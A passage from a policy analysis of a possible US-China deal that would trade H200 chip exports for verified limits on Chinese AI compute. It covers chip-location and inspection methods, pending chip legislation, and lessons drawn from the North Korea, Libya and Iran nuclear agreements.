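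The buyer supplies the required list of remote users, which covers only those it intends to serve. The rule doesn't require a Chinese cloud company to open its usage logs to anyone who wants to compare them with the list. Cloud companies must also promise not to pass model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to anyone the licence doesn't name unless BIS agrees. This promise is probably the hardest to check, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

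BIS intends to confirm the exporters' certifications routinely, by whatever methods it considers appropriate. According to Mondaq (2026), BIS was due to receive at least $10 million in the 2026 budget to enforce restrictions on who uses such chips and for what. CNAS calls the conditions "almost entirely unenforceable". That seems fair for the conditions on use, but BIS can enforce the test and, if it wants to, the cap. Enforcing them would not show how much computing power China has.

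### Locating a chip

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, separate three things a government might want to verify: where a chip is, who uses it and what it computes. They mainly want to catch smugglers, but they expect the same methods to help monitor future agreements on AI. A smuggling investigator, however, mostly needs to know whether a chip sold to Malaysia is in China. Under a compute limit, chips would be in China legally, and inspectors would need to know which building each one was in and what else was there.

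The cheapest way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through ordinary fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2, or 1,000 km. It may be much closer, since processing and winding cables add to the time. It can be farther away only if the signal travelled faster than it does in fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious inspector would assume a limit of 1,500 km.

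A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would therefore show that a chip was not in China, because Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 1,900 km away. A reply that fast would show much less about a chip that was supposed to be in China. If the server were in Beijing, the chip could be anywhere within 1,000 km, which is nearly as far as Shanghai. Even a 1-millisecond reply to a server in Hong Kong, where Chinese companies keep many of their H200s, would not show whether the chip was across the border in Shenzhen. To tie a chip to one building, the server would have to be in or next to that building, where the Chinese authorities could tamper with the server.

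A slow reply proves very little, because an operator can add delay on purpose. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. The method also works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network, so it would miss a theft during shipping. But it is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the server network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is reportedly preparing one for its Blackwell chips.

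Inspectors would also need to know which chips each data centre should contain. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to create a registry of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare its chips with the registry. Visits are expensive, but Avellar and Grunewald consider them highly effective.

Owners can still deceive inspectors. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, servers that were already gone were replaced with non-working copies bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch on some machines and have each chip prove its identity with its secret key.

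Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing and inspectors choose 60 serial numbers at random, the chance that at least one of those chips is missing is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The chance is almost the same whether the site is supposed to have 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest checking a random sample of chips without a visit. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chosen chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. The burden would be small. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% of 1,056 Nvidia chips needed replacing each year, which would be 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000. But meeting the deadline would show only that a chip had been in the country, and a Chinese owner might worry about what American officials had done to it before returning it.

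### Identifying the user

Even a chip's precise location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a server in Singapore. It could be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a training cluster controlled by a middleman with ties to China.

Exporters mainly deal with this by checking their customers before a sale. Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough checks, in which exporters would collect the names of a buyer's owners, directors and subsidiaries and compare them with US lists of restricted companies. These checks can expose a simple front company, but they depend on corporate records that may be incomplete, and they can't show who uses the chips later. A cloud company's records could show this if the company kept them honestly. Customers can split their work among several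 providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Negotiators may not need to settle who uses the chips. A ceiling on China's total computing power or on the size of a training run applies whether ByteDance or a military laboratory runs the chips. The user's identity matters mainly if Washington insists on keeping the Chinese military away from American chips, as it does in the H200 rule. A deal without that condition would be easier to verify but much harder to defend in Congress.

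### Checking the computation

Cloud companies already keep records for billing from which an auditor can estimate how much computing each customer has done:

computation = peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Running for 30 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H200s would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total doesn't show whether the customer was training a model or serving one to the public. To show that it had not broken a training limit, an operator would have to declare what all its chips had been doing. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". Inspectors would verify as much of the declared work as they could, then calculate whether the unverified hours were enough for a violation.

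Suppose inspectors verify 6.9 million of the 7.2 million chip-hours in that month, or about 96%. In the other 300,000 chip-hours, chips running at 40% of peak speed would perform roughly 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the 10²⁴ ceiling in the draft treaty described earlier. At full speed, they would perform more than twice as many operations as the ceiling allows. Inspectors would have to assume the highest speed a cheater could plausibly reach, so even 4% of the hours might be too many to leave unverified.

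One way to verify declared work is to rerun part of it and compare the results. No company would want to hand its code and models to a foreign government, so the rerun would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart list such data centres among the projects that must start early. Some chips also have a secure area that can help prove what code they ran. But Ansari finds that the version on AI chips does not yet work across several chips, so it could not verify a large training run.

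A cruder method requires no access to code. Scher and Thiergart describe wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links could carry the text a group generated, but they would be too slow for groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would check the wiring and leave cameras to watch it. The method would not stop separate groups from generating text for reinforcement learning.

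### Chips that need permission to run

These methods can reveal a violation, but none disables delivered chips. In the deal imagined at the start, China would keep 60,000 H200s if inspectors found a violation after the second lot. If the chips needed regular permission to run, China could lose the use of those chips as well as the remaining deliveries.

Ansari describes several designs. In one, the chip carries a digital licence with an expiry date and falls to 1% of its normal performance if nobody renews it. In another, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each count down an allowance of computation and disable part of the chip when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand such circuits, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

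Under a deal, each licence might last three months, and inspectors would report before it expired. After a violation, all the chips delivered so far would become nearly useless at once, and China would keep only the models it had already trained on them.

Nobody has publicly shown a working version of this for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop controls inside the chip, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. A deal could skip the second wait if it covered only newly sold chips. Work that began in early 2027 would then produce chips with these controls between mid-2028 and early 2031, when chips of the H200's strength may be worth much less to China. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one add-on version for existing chips in less than two years. The January 2026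 rule might also need changing, because it covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

China would have the chips, and its engineers could take as long as they liked to defeat the lock. Ansari argues that the lock need not be unbreakable if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is also the standard in nuclear verification. That would still require inspectors to visit.

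The table combines Ansari's ratings with those from the two other studies. Avellar and Grunewald included only methods they thought could be running within about a year.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | How many chips are at a site | Usable now |
| Customer checks | Who is buying | In use; stricter checks within a year |
| Timing of replies | Roughly where a chip is | About a year |
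| Registry | Which chips should be where | Needs engineering but no new research |
| Audits of cloud records | How much computing each customer used | About a year |
| Re-running declared work | What the chips computed | Needs research and a trusted data centre |
| Metering inside the chip | How much the chip computed | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| Expiring licences | Nothing by themselves; they disable the chip | 18 months to 4 years of development |

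### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, as they have every year for half a century, and the final text was not yet public.

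The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for controlled AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism can be outside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes periodic audits at the customer's site. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's page *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also accept timed replies, or certification by an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could move things before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department could fix this when it writes the rules.

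Chipmakers have given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The claim that tracking is infeasible has been hard to believe since the end of November, when Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits.

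The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund argues that American companies could export more chips with location checks. Without them, it says, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more generous approvals, which let smugglers divert large numbers. This makes sense for a buyer in Malaysia, who could show that the chips had stayed there, but location checks do little for a licensed buyer in China. CNAS proposes them as an added safeguard for chips sold under the H200 rule, to help catch transfers to military sites, but its proposal offers no extra chips in return.

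Washington could license more chips to Chinese companies that accept more monitoring. For example, it might license 20,000 H200s for a company that provides only certifications, and 60,000 for one that also registers every chip and admits inspectors at short notice. Chinese companies would then have a reason to ask Beijing to allow the inspections. Better chips would be a stronger incentive than more H200s, but another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

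### What monitored imports leave out

Perfect monitoring of American chips would still cover only part of China's computing power. The share is:

coverage = monitored compute ÷ total compute

Suppose China has 2 units of imported compute, all of it monitored, and 1 unit of domestic compute. Inspectors can account for 2 of the 3 units, or 67%. If domestic compute grows to 4 units, they can account for only 2 of 6, or 33%, although nobody has moved or hidden an imported chip. If the agreed national ceiling was 5 units, China would have exceeded it by 1 while passing every inspection. Adding one unit of smuggled chips would reduce coverage to 2 of 7, or 29%.

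A national limit therefore requires access to Chinese-made chips too, and few of the remote methods would work on them. Nvidia can't install tracking software on a Huawei processor. Huawei could write its own, but Washington would have as much reason to distrust that software as Beijing has to distrust Nvidia's. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on site visits and chip counts.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and put less effort into searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many smaller sites. Only a few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Beijing would have to let inspectors see what SMIC produces. It would also have to declare the processors SMIC had already made, and inspectors would have to judge whether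 the declaration was complete. In the late 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because it mainly checked what countries declared.

Monitoring only the imported chips would be enough to verify a narrower promise. If China agreed to keep all its licensed H200s at three named sites, or never to use more than 5,000 of them in one cluster, its domestic chips would not affect compliance. Such a promise would barely limit China's total computing power, so Washington should offer little in return.

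### Chinese objections and monitors both sides could inspect

Beijing objected to possible tracking in the summer of 2025, when regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20 and the company denied that its chips had kill switches or back doors. That August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some chip shipments at high risk of diversion to China, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. The report did not show that Nvidia had put anything in the H20 itself, but it gave Chinese officials a reason to suspect hidden American tracking.

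The Chip Security Act would provide for tracking chips but not for shutting them down remotely. However, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they could connect. If China accepted tracking now, it might reasonably expect Washington to ask for an off-switch next. That risk also makes relief less valuable, because a factory or hospital could not safely depend on chips that Washington might switch off.

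Some engineers have proposed monitors that both sides could examine. Ansari describes a design by Petrie and colleagues in which a separate processor, sealed in an enclosure with the AI chip, records how much computation the chip has done. They recommend building it from open-source parts so that Chinese engineers could study it. Published plans don't prove that the factory followed them, so each side would also have to pick finished chips at random and take them apart. Ansari notes that the strictest proposed standard for AI audits includes destroying hardware samples to test them, but its proposers say it is not yet feasible.

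Even a fully open design does not settle who could switch the chips off. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring each licence to be approved by all or a majority of a group of governments. If Washington and Beijing both had to approve every renewal, Washington could disable the chips by withholding its approval. If both had to approve a shutdown, Beijing could block one meant to punish it. A majority vote that included other countries would avoid both problems, but the two governments would have to agree on which countries to include. Ansari finds that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

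A small sale could avoid the problem by leaving out the remote shutdown switch. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. For 10,000 H200s at one declared site, American and Chinese inspectors could jointly seal the servers, watch the doors with cameras that both sides had examined, and check 60 serial numbers on each visit. The chips would not have to send anything to Washington, but China would have to let American inspectors into the data centre.

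## The order of steps and the lessons of North Korea, Libya and Iran

The United States and China would have to agree on who acts first before the United States could ship even 10,000 H200s to a jointly inspected site. If the United States ships first, China can break its promise and keep the chips. But if China has to admit inspectors and hold back its own construction first, the United States can keep what it has learned and ship nothing.

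### Dividing the exchange into small steps

Negotiators can reduce this risk with action-for-action sequencing. One side takes a small step, the other checks it and responds with its own, and the next pair of steps begins only when both have finished. The United States, China, North Korea and three other countries endorsed this approach in September 2005, during talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons.

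In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock treat reciprocity as one of the conditions for getting a hostile government to change its policy. The government must believe that it won't get the benefits without making concessions, and that the other side will deliver them if it does. An offer can therefore fail if the benefits come too early, because the government may see no need to concede, or too late, because it may doubt they will come at all.

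Small steps limit what Washington can lose:

chips lost = chips per delivery × deliveries made before Washington discovers a violation

Delivering chips in lots of 10,000 instead of 30,000 would limit the loss after two deliveries to 20,000 chips instead of 60,000. Inspections that found a violation sooner would also reduce the loss.

The last few steps are harder to protect against cheating. Suppose Washington promises 120,000 chips in 12 equal lots, and breaking the limit would be worth as much to China as 35,000 chips. After the eighth lot, China still has 40,000 chips to lose by cheating. After the ninth, it has only 30,000 to lose, which is less than it would gain. To remove this incentive, the deliveries could continue for as long as the limit does, or the most valuable ones could come last. Washington also has less reason to keep shipping once it knows where China's large data centres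 are, unless it expects to learn something new from future inspections.

### What the 1994 Agreed Framework exchanged

On October 21, 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, which ended an 18-month crisis over North Korea's threat to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea would give up reactors suited to making plutonium for bombs and receive two modern reactors less suited to it. The main terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, came due in this order:

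| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Freezes a small reactor and the plant that extracts plutonium from its used fuel; stops building two larger reactors | Supply fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year |
| After much of the first new reactor is built | Satisfies inspectors about all its nuclear material, past and present | Then deliver the reactor's key nuclear parts |
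| As those parts arrive | Lets the used fuel leave the country | Complete the first reactor, originally due in 2003 |
| Before the second new reactor is finished | Dismantles the frozen plants | Complete the second reactor |

The two countries also promised to move towards normal relations, and the United States promised to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons.

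The early terms were well matched, since North Korea could restart a frozen reactor and the United States could stop sending oil. But the agreement postponed the most informative inspections, those of suspected waste sites, for at least five years (Congressional Research Service, 2001). These inspections might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted to know. The CIA thought that enough for one or two bombs was unaccounted for.

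The IAEA expected its full investigation to take three or four years, so Washington pressed North Korea to let the agency start early. North Korea could refuse because the agreement tied the inspections to progress on the new reactors. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had warned that delays in building the reactors could delay the inspections.

Construction of the reactors fell years behind schedule. KEDO, an international consortium, was responsible for the project, and Japan and South Korea financed and supplied the reactors. North Korea's 1998 missile test strained relations and contributed to the delays. Workers broke ground only in August 2001 and poured the first concrete a year later. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that the reactors were generally not expected until well beyond 2010.

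The annual cost of the oil deliveries rose from about $30 million in 1995 to more than $100 million, and the US government had to find the money every year. KEDO, which was short of funds, missed a delivery deadline. North Korea reacted mildly, and the Arms Control Association suggests this may be because it had contributed to the delay itself.

A chip deal could avoid some of these problems by using chips that Nvidia has already made and scheduling inspections by date. Then a manufacturer's delay would not postpone the inspections or look like bad faith.

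### How the agreement collapsed

In October 2002 James Kelly, a senior American diplomat, told North Korean officials that the United States knew they had a programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment is a route to a bomb that does not need the plutonium plants North Korea had frozen. The US State Department announced in *North Korea Nuclear Program Violates Treaty Commitments* (2002) that the officials had acknowledged the programme.

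What the North Korean officials had said was less clear. *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002) reports that Kelly had not shown them the evidence for his claim. North Korean officials told the journalist Don Oberdorfer that they had only asserted a right to possess nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea later admitted the programme existed.

KEDO suspended the oil on November 14. Four weeks later North Korea announced that it would restart the plants, which had been frozen for eight years. The inspectors left on December 31, and on January 10, 2003, about eight weeks after the oil was suspended, North Korea declared that it was leaving the treaty.

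Washington blamed the secret enrichment programme, which Kelly said was already several years old. The leaders of Japan and South Korea agreed that it violated the framework. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Nuclear Crisis*, North Korea's foreign ministry replied that the United States had broken every article of the framework. The reactors were years late and American sanctions remained. President Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and his administration had listed it as a possible nuclear target. The ministry also published a confidential clause that it said postponed inspections until the first reactor's turbines and generators had arrived.

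The ministry had denied that Washington had kept any of its commitments. A month later, after the oil deliveries stopped, it called them the only commitment that Washington had kept, according to the Acronym Institute's *'Time to Decide Who Is to Blame for the Collapse'* (2002).

Both governments had real grievances. But if Kelly was right about how old the programme was, North Korea could not have started it in response to Bush's speech, which came only nine months before the confrontation. Some American officials wanted the agreement to fail. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework".

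North Korea could reverse much of the agreement after it collapsed. The agreement had put about 8,000 used fuel rods into storage but never reached the stage at which they would leave the country. By 2004 American officials believed that North Korea had probably extracted plutonium from most or all of them and might have made four to six bombs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). Still, Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, estimated that without the freeze North Korea could have had as many as 100 bombs by 2003. His figure is a guess about what North Korea would have built, but even a much lower one would mean that the agreement was valuable despite its failure.

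A compute limit would resemble this freeze because China would keep its chips and could link them into larger clusters soon after leaving the deal. A limit on imported chips alone would also not cover Huawei's processors, much as the freeze did not cover uranium enrichment.

### How Libya disarmed

Libya gave up its most dangerous equipment first and received relief afterwards. In March 2003 its intelligence officials approached Britain about ending the country's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. In October German and Italian authorities stopped a ship bound for Libya with parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Libya then secretly let in American and British experts, and on December 19 it publicly renounced the programmes.

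On January 8, 2004, the three governments agreed on a checklist of items to remove first. The teams arrived ten days later, according to DeSutter (2004), in *Testimony of Paula A. DeSutter*, a statement to the Senate by the American official who coordinated the work. IAEA officials sealed the nuclear weapon designs before an American and British team flew them out. Relief came in three stages, which she described that September in testimony published as DeSutter (2004), in *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*:

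| Phase in 2004 | What happened in Libya | What Washington then did |
|---|---|---|
| I | Teams removed weapon designs, uranium gas, centrifuges and missile guidance parts | Lifted travel restrictions and let American companies negotiate their return |
| II | Teams removed over 1,000 tons of equipment; Libya destroyed over 3,000 chemical munitions | Allowed most trade and investment and opened a diplomatic office |
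| III | Experts visited sites and interviewed scientists to check that nothing remained | Ended most other sanctions and released over $1 billion in frozen assets |

Libya took the larger risk because its centrifuges were in Tennessee, where it could not restart them, while the United States could reimpose sanctions. The United States did not restore full diplomatic relations until 2006.

Officials disagreed about whether Libya's disarmament was part of a bargain. DeSutter told Congress that Washington and London had offered no specific rewards. But Flynt Leverett, a former National Security Council official, wrote that Washington had offered an "explicit quid pro quo" in which sanctions would end in return for verified disarmament. The relief that followed each phase fits his account better, even if nobody had written down the stages in advance.

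### Why Libya agreed

Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Libya announced that decision six days after American forces captured Saddam Hussein, but it had approached Britain before the invasion began. Martin Indyk, who led secret talks with Libya under President Clinton, said that Libyan officials offered to give up their weapons programmes as early as 1999. But Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges the following year, so the offer doesn't show that it had already decided to disarm.

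Sanctions had done Libya serious damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Disarming Libya* lists their cost and the attraction of renewed foreign investment among the likely reasons for Libya's decision to disarm. The country's oil industry depended on American technology, and the head of its national oil company said his staff were searching junkyards for parts to recondition.

Jentleson and Whytock conclude that the threat of force helped but was probably not the most important factor. They also credit the sanctions, intelligence that showed Libya how much Washington knew, and officials in Tripoli who wanted foreign investment. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, repeatedly sought assurances that Washington wanted to change his policies, not remove him. His insistence on these assurances was one of the last obstacles to the agreement, and Jentleson and Whytock call them "absolutely crucial."

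The inspections had limits even with this much cooperation. DeSutter said in 2004 that the United States had verified Libya's disarmament "with reasonable certainty". In November 2011 a new Libyan government reported two chemical weapons stockpiles that Gaddafi's government had never declared, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*. Gaddafi had also held back the last of his highly enriched uranium for a month in 2009, long after Washington had lifted most sanctions.

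### What other governments learned from Gaddafi's fall

An uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. The UN Security Council authorised a no-fly zone in March, NATO enforced it, and rebels killed him in October. Common Dreams (2013) reported that North Korea saw his fate as proof that it had been right to build nuclear weapons. Hard-liners in Iran used his fate to argue against any concessions in their nuclear talks. An analyst quoted in the article said the intervention had left Moscow and Beijing feeling deceived, which made them less likely to approve another soon.

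Gaddafi might not have had a bomb in 2011 even if he had kept his nuclear programme. The IAEA found no evidence that Libya had taken steps to build a weapon, and some of its centrifuges were still in their packing containers. But governments deciding whether to disarm could see that the assurances to Gaddafi had not lasted.

### Withdrawal and snapback in the Iran agreement

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions, although IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. It had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia before the withdrawal, while Washington could restore its sanctions by decree. The side whose steps are harder to reverse therefore loses more if the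 other side leaves, even after keeping every promise.

The agreement also had a procedure known as snapback, which a Security Council resolution put into effect. A participant that believed another had seriously violated the agreement could notify the council, and the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany began the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

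Chip licences could work in a similar way. Each could expire after three months, so that deliveries would stop unless inspectors had reported compliance. Washington would not need a United Nations vote to do this.

The agreement also allowed Iran to stop keeping some or all of its commitments if sanctions returned, and Iran cited this provision when it began to exceed the limits in 2019. A chip deal could give China a more gradual remedy by letting it postpone the next inspection, and later exceed the limit, if a delivery was more than 30 days late and inspectors had found no violation.

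### Where China differs

North Korea and Libya had little economic power over the United States, but China has more. Carmakers ran short of magnets soon after Beijing began requiring export licences for some rare earths and magnets in April 2025. The United States would therefore have more to lose by breaking a promise to China, which makes small reciprocal steps more credible. It would also find it much harder to make China take a large step first, as Libya did.

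Libya and North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors were asking about weapons programmes that both countries had already promised not to have. China has made no promise to limit its AI computing power. It would be giving up something lawful and commercially valuable, and would expect concessions in return for each inspection as well as for the limit itself.

In one respect China would risk less than Libya did, because its chips and factories would stay in the country. If Washington stopped deliveries, China could resume building large clusters, but it could not recover the lost time, and Washington would still know where its data centres were.

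The assurances to Gaddafi have only a loose parallel in a chip deal, which wouldn't obviously threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. But Beijing suspects that Washington wants to hold China back permanently. An American promise not to tighten other chip controls while the deal lasted might ease that suspicion. Washington would have to accept the limit it had negotiated and not treat it as the first of many.

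### An illustrative schedule for chips

The following schedule uses invented figures. It begins with information, which both sides can exchange without giving up much, and delays relief from export controls on memory until inspectors can see where the memory goes.

| Quarter | China's step | Washington's step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares every data centre above 80 million TPP, the equivalent of about 5,000 H200s | Introduces no new chip restrictions |
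| 2 | Admits inspectors to one declared site | Licenses 10,000 H200s for that site but does not let them ship yet |
| 3 to 6 | Keeps every data centre below 800 million TPP and admits inspectors to two sites a quarter, chosen at short notice | Allows 10,000 H200s to ship each quarter after a satisfactory report |
| 7 onwards | Accepts a ceiling on all its AI chips and admits inspectors to chip factories and packaging plants | Allows 30,000 H200s a quarter and small lots of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) |

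Either government could stop at any point. The losses below add up from one row to the next:

| The deal stops after | If China stops, Washington has lost | If Washington stops, China has lost |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration | Three months in which it could have tightened the controls | Secrecy about its largest sites |
| The pilot inspection | Three more months, but no chips | Details of one site's equipment and layout |
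| The third small delivery | 30,000 H200s | Up to nine months in which it could have built larger data centres, and details of six more sites |
| The second large delivery | 100,000 H200s in total, and some memory | Secrecy about its total stock and factory output, and any computing power it gave up to stay under the ceiling |

In the last two rows, China would keep the delivered chips, which would partly make up for its losses. It would also be free to build again. But Washington's losses are small for most of the schedule. Thirty thousand H200s are about 1% of China's estimated stock of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and 100,000 are less than 4%. China would have revealed its largest sites before receiving any chips.

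Beijing might therefore refuse the first row as it stands. Washington could offer to declare its own large data centres in return, or admit Chinese inspectors to an American site during the pilot. It could also bring forward a little HBM, which Beijing seems to want more than H200s, but inspectors would then have to visit a packaging plant earlier.

The two governments should agree in advance how to handle a disputed finding. When KEDO stopped all oil shipments in 2002, North Korea announced within a month that it would restart its reactors. Under a chip deal, Washington could hold back one delivery while technical experts from both countries examined the evidence, and cancel the rest only if the experts had not resolved the matter within 60 days. China could likewise postpone one inspection over a late delivery without expelling the inspectors. A side that wanted the deal to fail could still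 exploit these rules, but it would be harder for it to present a minor dispute as a reason to end the agreement.

The ceiling in quarter 7 may come too early. The IAEA expected to need three or four years to verify North Korea's nuclear material, and inspectors in China would have far more items to count, at far more sites. If they started counting in quarter 1 and needed three years, Washington would make six large deliveries, totaling 180,000 H200s, before it knew whether China was under the ceiling. Keeping each delivery at 10,000 until the count was complete would reduce that total to 60,000, but China would have to wait three years for the larger deliveries.

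## Whether China could rely on an American promise

China would have to wait three years for the larger deliveries. If the schedule began in January 2027, inspectors would finish counting at the end of 2029, almost a year after Donald Trump's term ends. Beijing would have to guess whether the next president would keep Trump's promise, whether Congress would forbid the deliveries before they were due, and whether Trump's own officials would carry out what he had agreed to.

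### What a president can promise alone

Trump can loosen the chip controls without a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves most decisions to the executive branch, and BIS opened H200 licences to China in January 2026 without new legislation. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, point out that the US government's share of H200 revenue has no basis in statute.

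The next president could withdraw the relief just as freely. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to countries around the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule, and BIS did not enforce it. But the rule stayed in the regulations for about 18 more months until, according to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. BIS could end the relief in the same way, by leaving a generous licensing policy in place but approving no licenses.

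Peter Harrell, a former Biden official, described a similar problem for Nvidia in an interview with Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case over export violations. If Trump merely shelves an investigation of the company, his successor can reopen it, so Harrell would want a pardon or a settlement in Nvidia's place. Beijing can't get anything that final from a president. The available forms of promise differ mainly in who can undo them:

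| Form of promise | Who must agree | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| BIS licence or rule | The president and his agencies | The same people, or their successors |
| Understanding between the two presidents | Trump and Xi | Either president or a successor; Congress can forbid what was promised |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | A later statute |
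| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice the president alone, usually after a notice period |

A later president could withdraw even from a treaty. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union in 1972, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking for another vote. The treaty did require six months' notice. The same requirement in a chip deal would give China time to receive two more quarterly deliveries and to plan for their end. An understanding like the Iran agreement, which Trump abandoned, would not give China that time.

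A statute would bind a later president more firmly, because he could not repeal it alone. But every chip bill that Congress was seriously considering in late 2026 would restrict sales.

### Review by Congress and compelled denial

The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of these bills for relief on finished chips. Its sponsor is Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would let Congress review licences for a weaker group of chips and require BIS to refuse every licence for a stronger group.

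The version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), offered for the House defence bill in June, puts the H200 in the weaker group. At least 30 days before approving a sale to a Chinese company, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the proposed licence, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. The wait would double to 60 days for licences submitted between July 10 and September 7. Congress could block the sale by enacting a joint resolution before the review period ended.

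Congress would find it very hard to block a sale, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature and a president who wanted the sale would veto it. Overriding him takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Congress reviews foreign arms sales in much the same way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. For Beijing, review would mean a month's delay and some unwelcome publicity, but a determined president could still go through with the sale.

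The certifications might be a bigger obstacle. BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. Inspectors could check what a company does with its chips from now on, but BIS could not certify a company that had already worked for the military.

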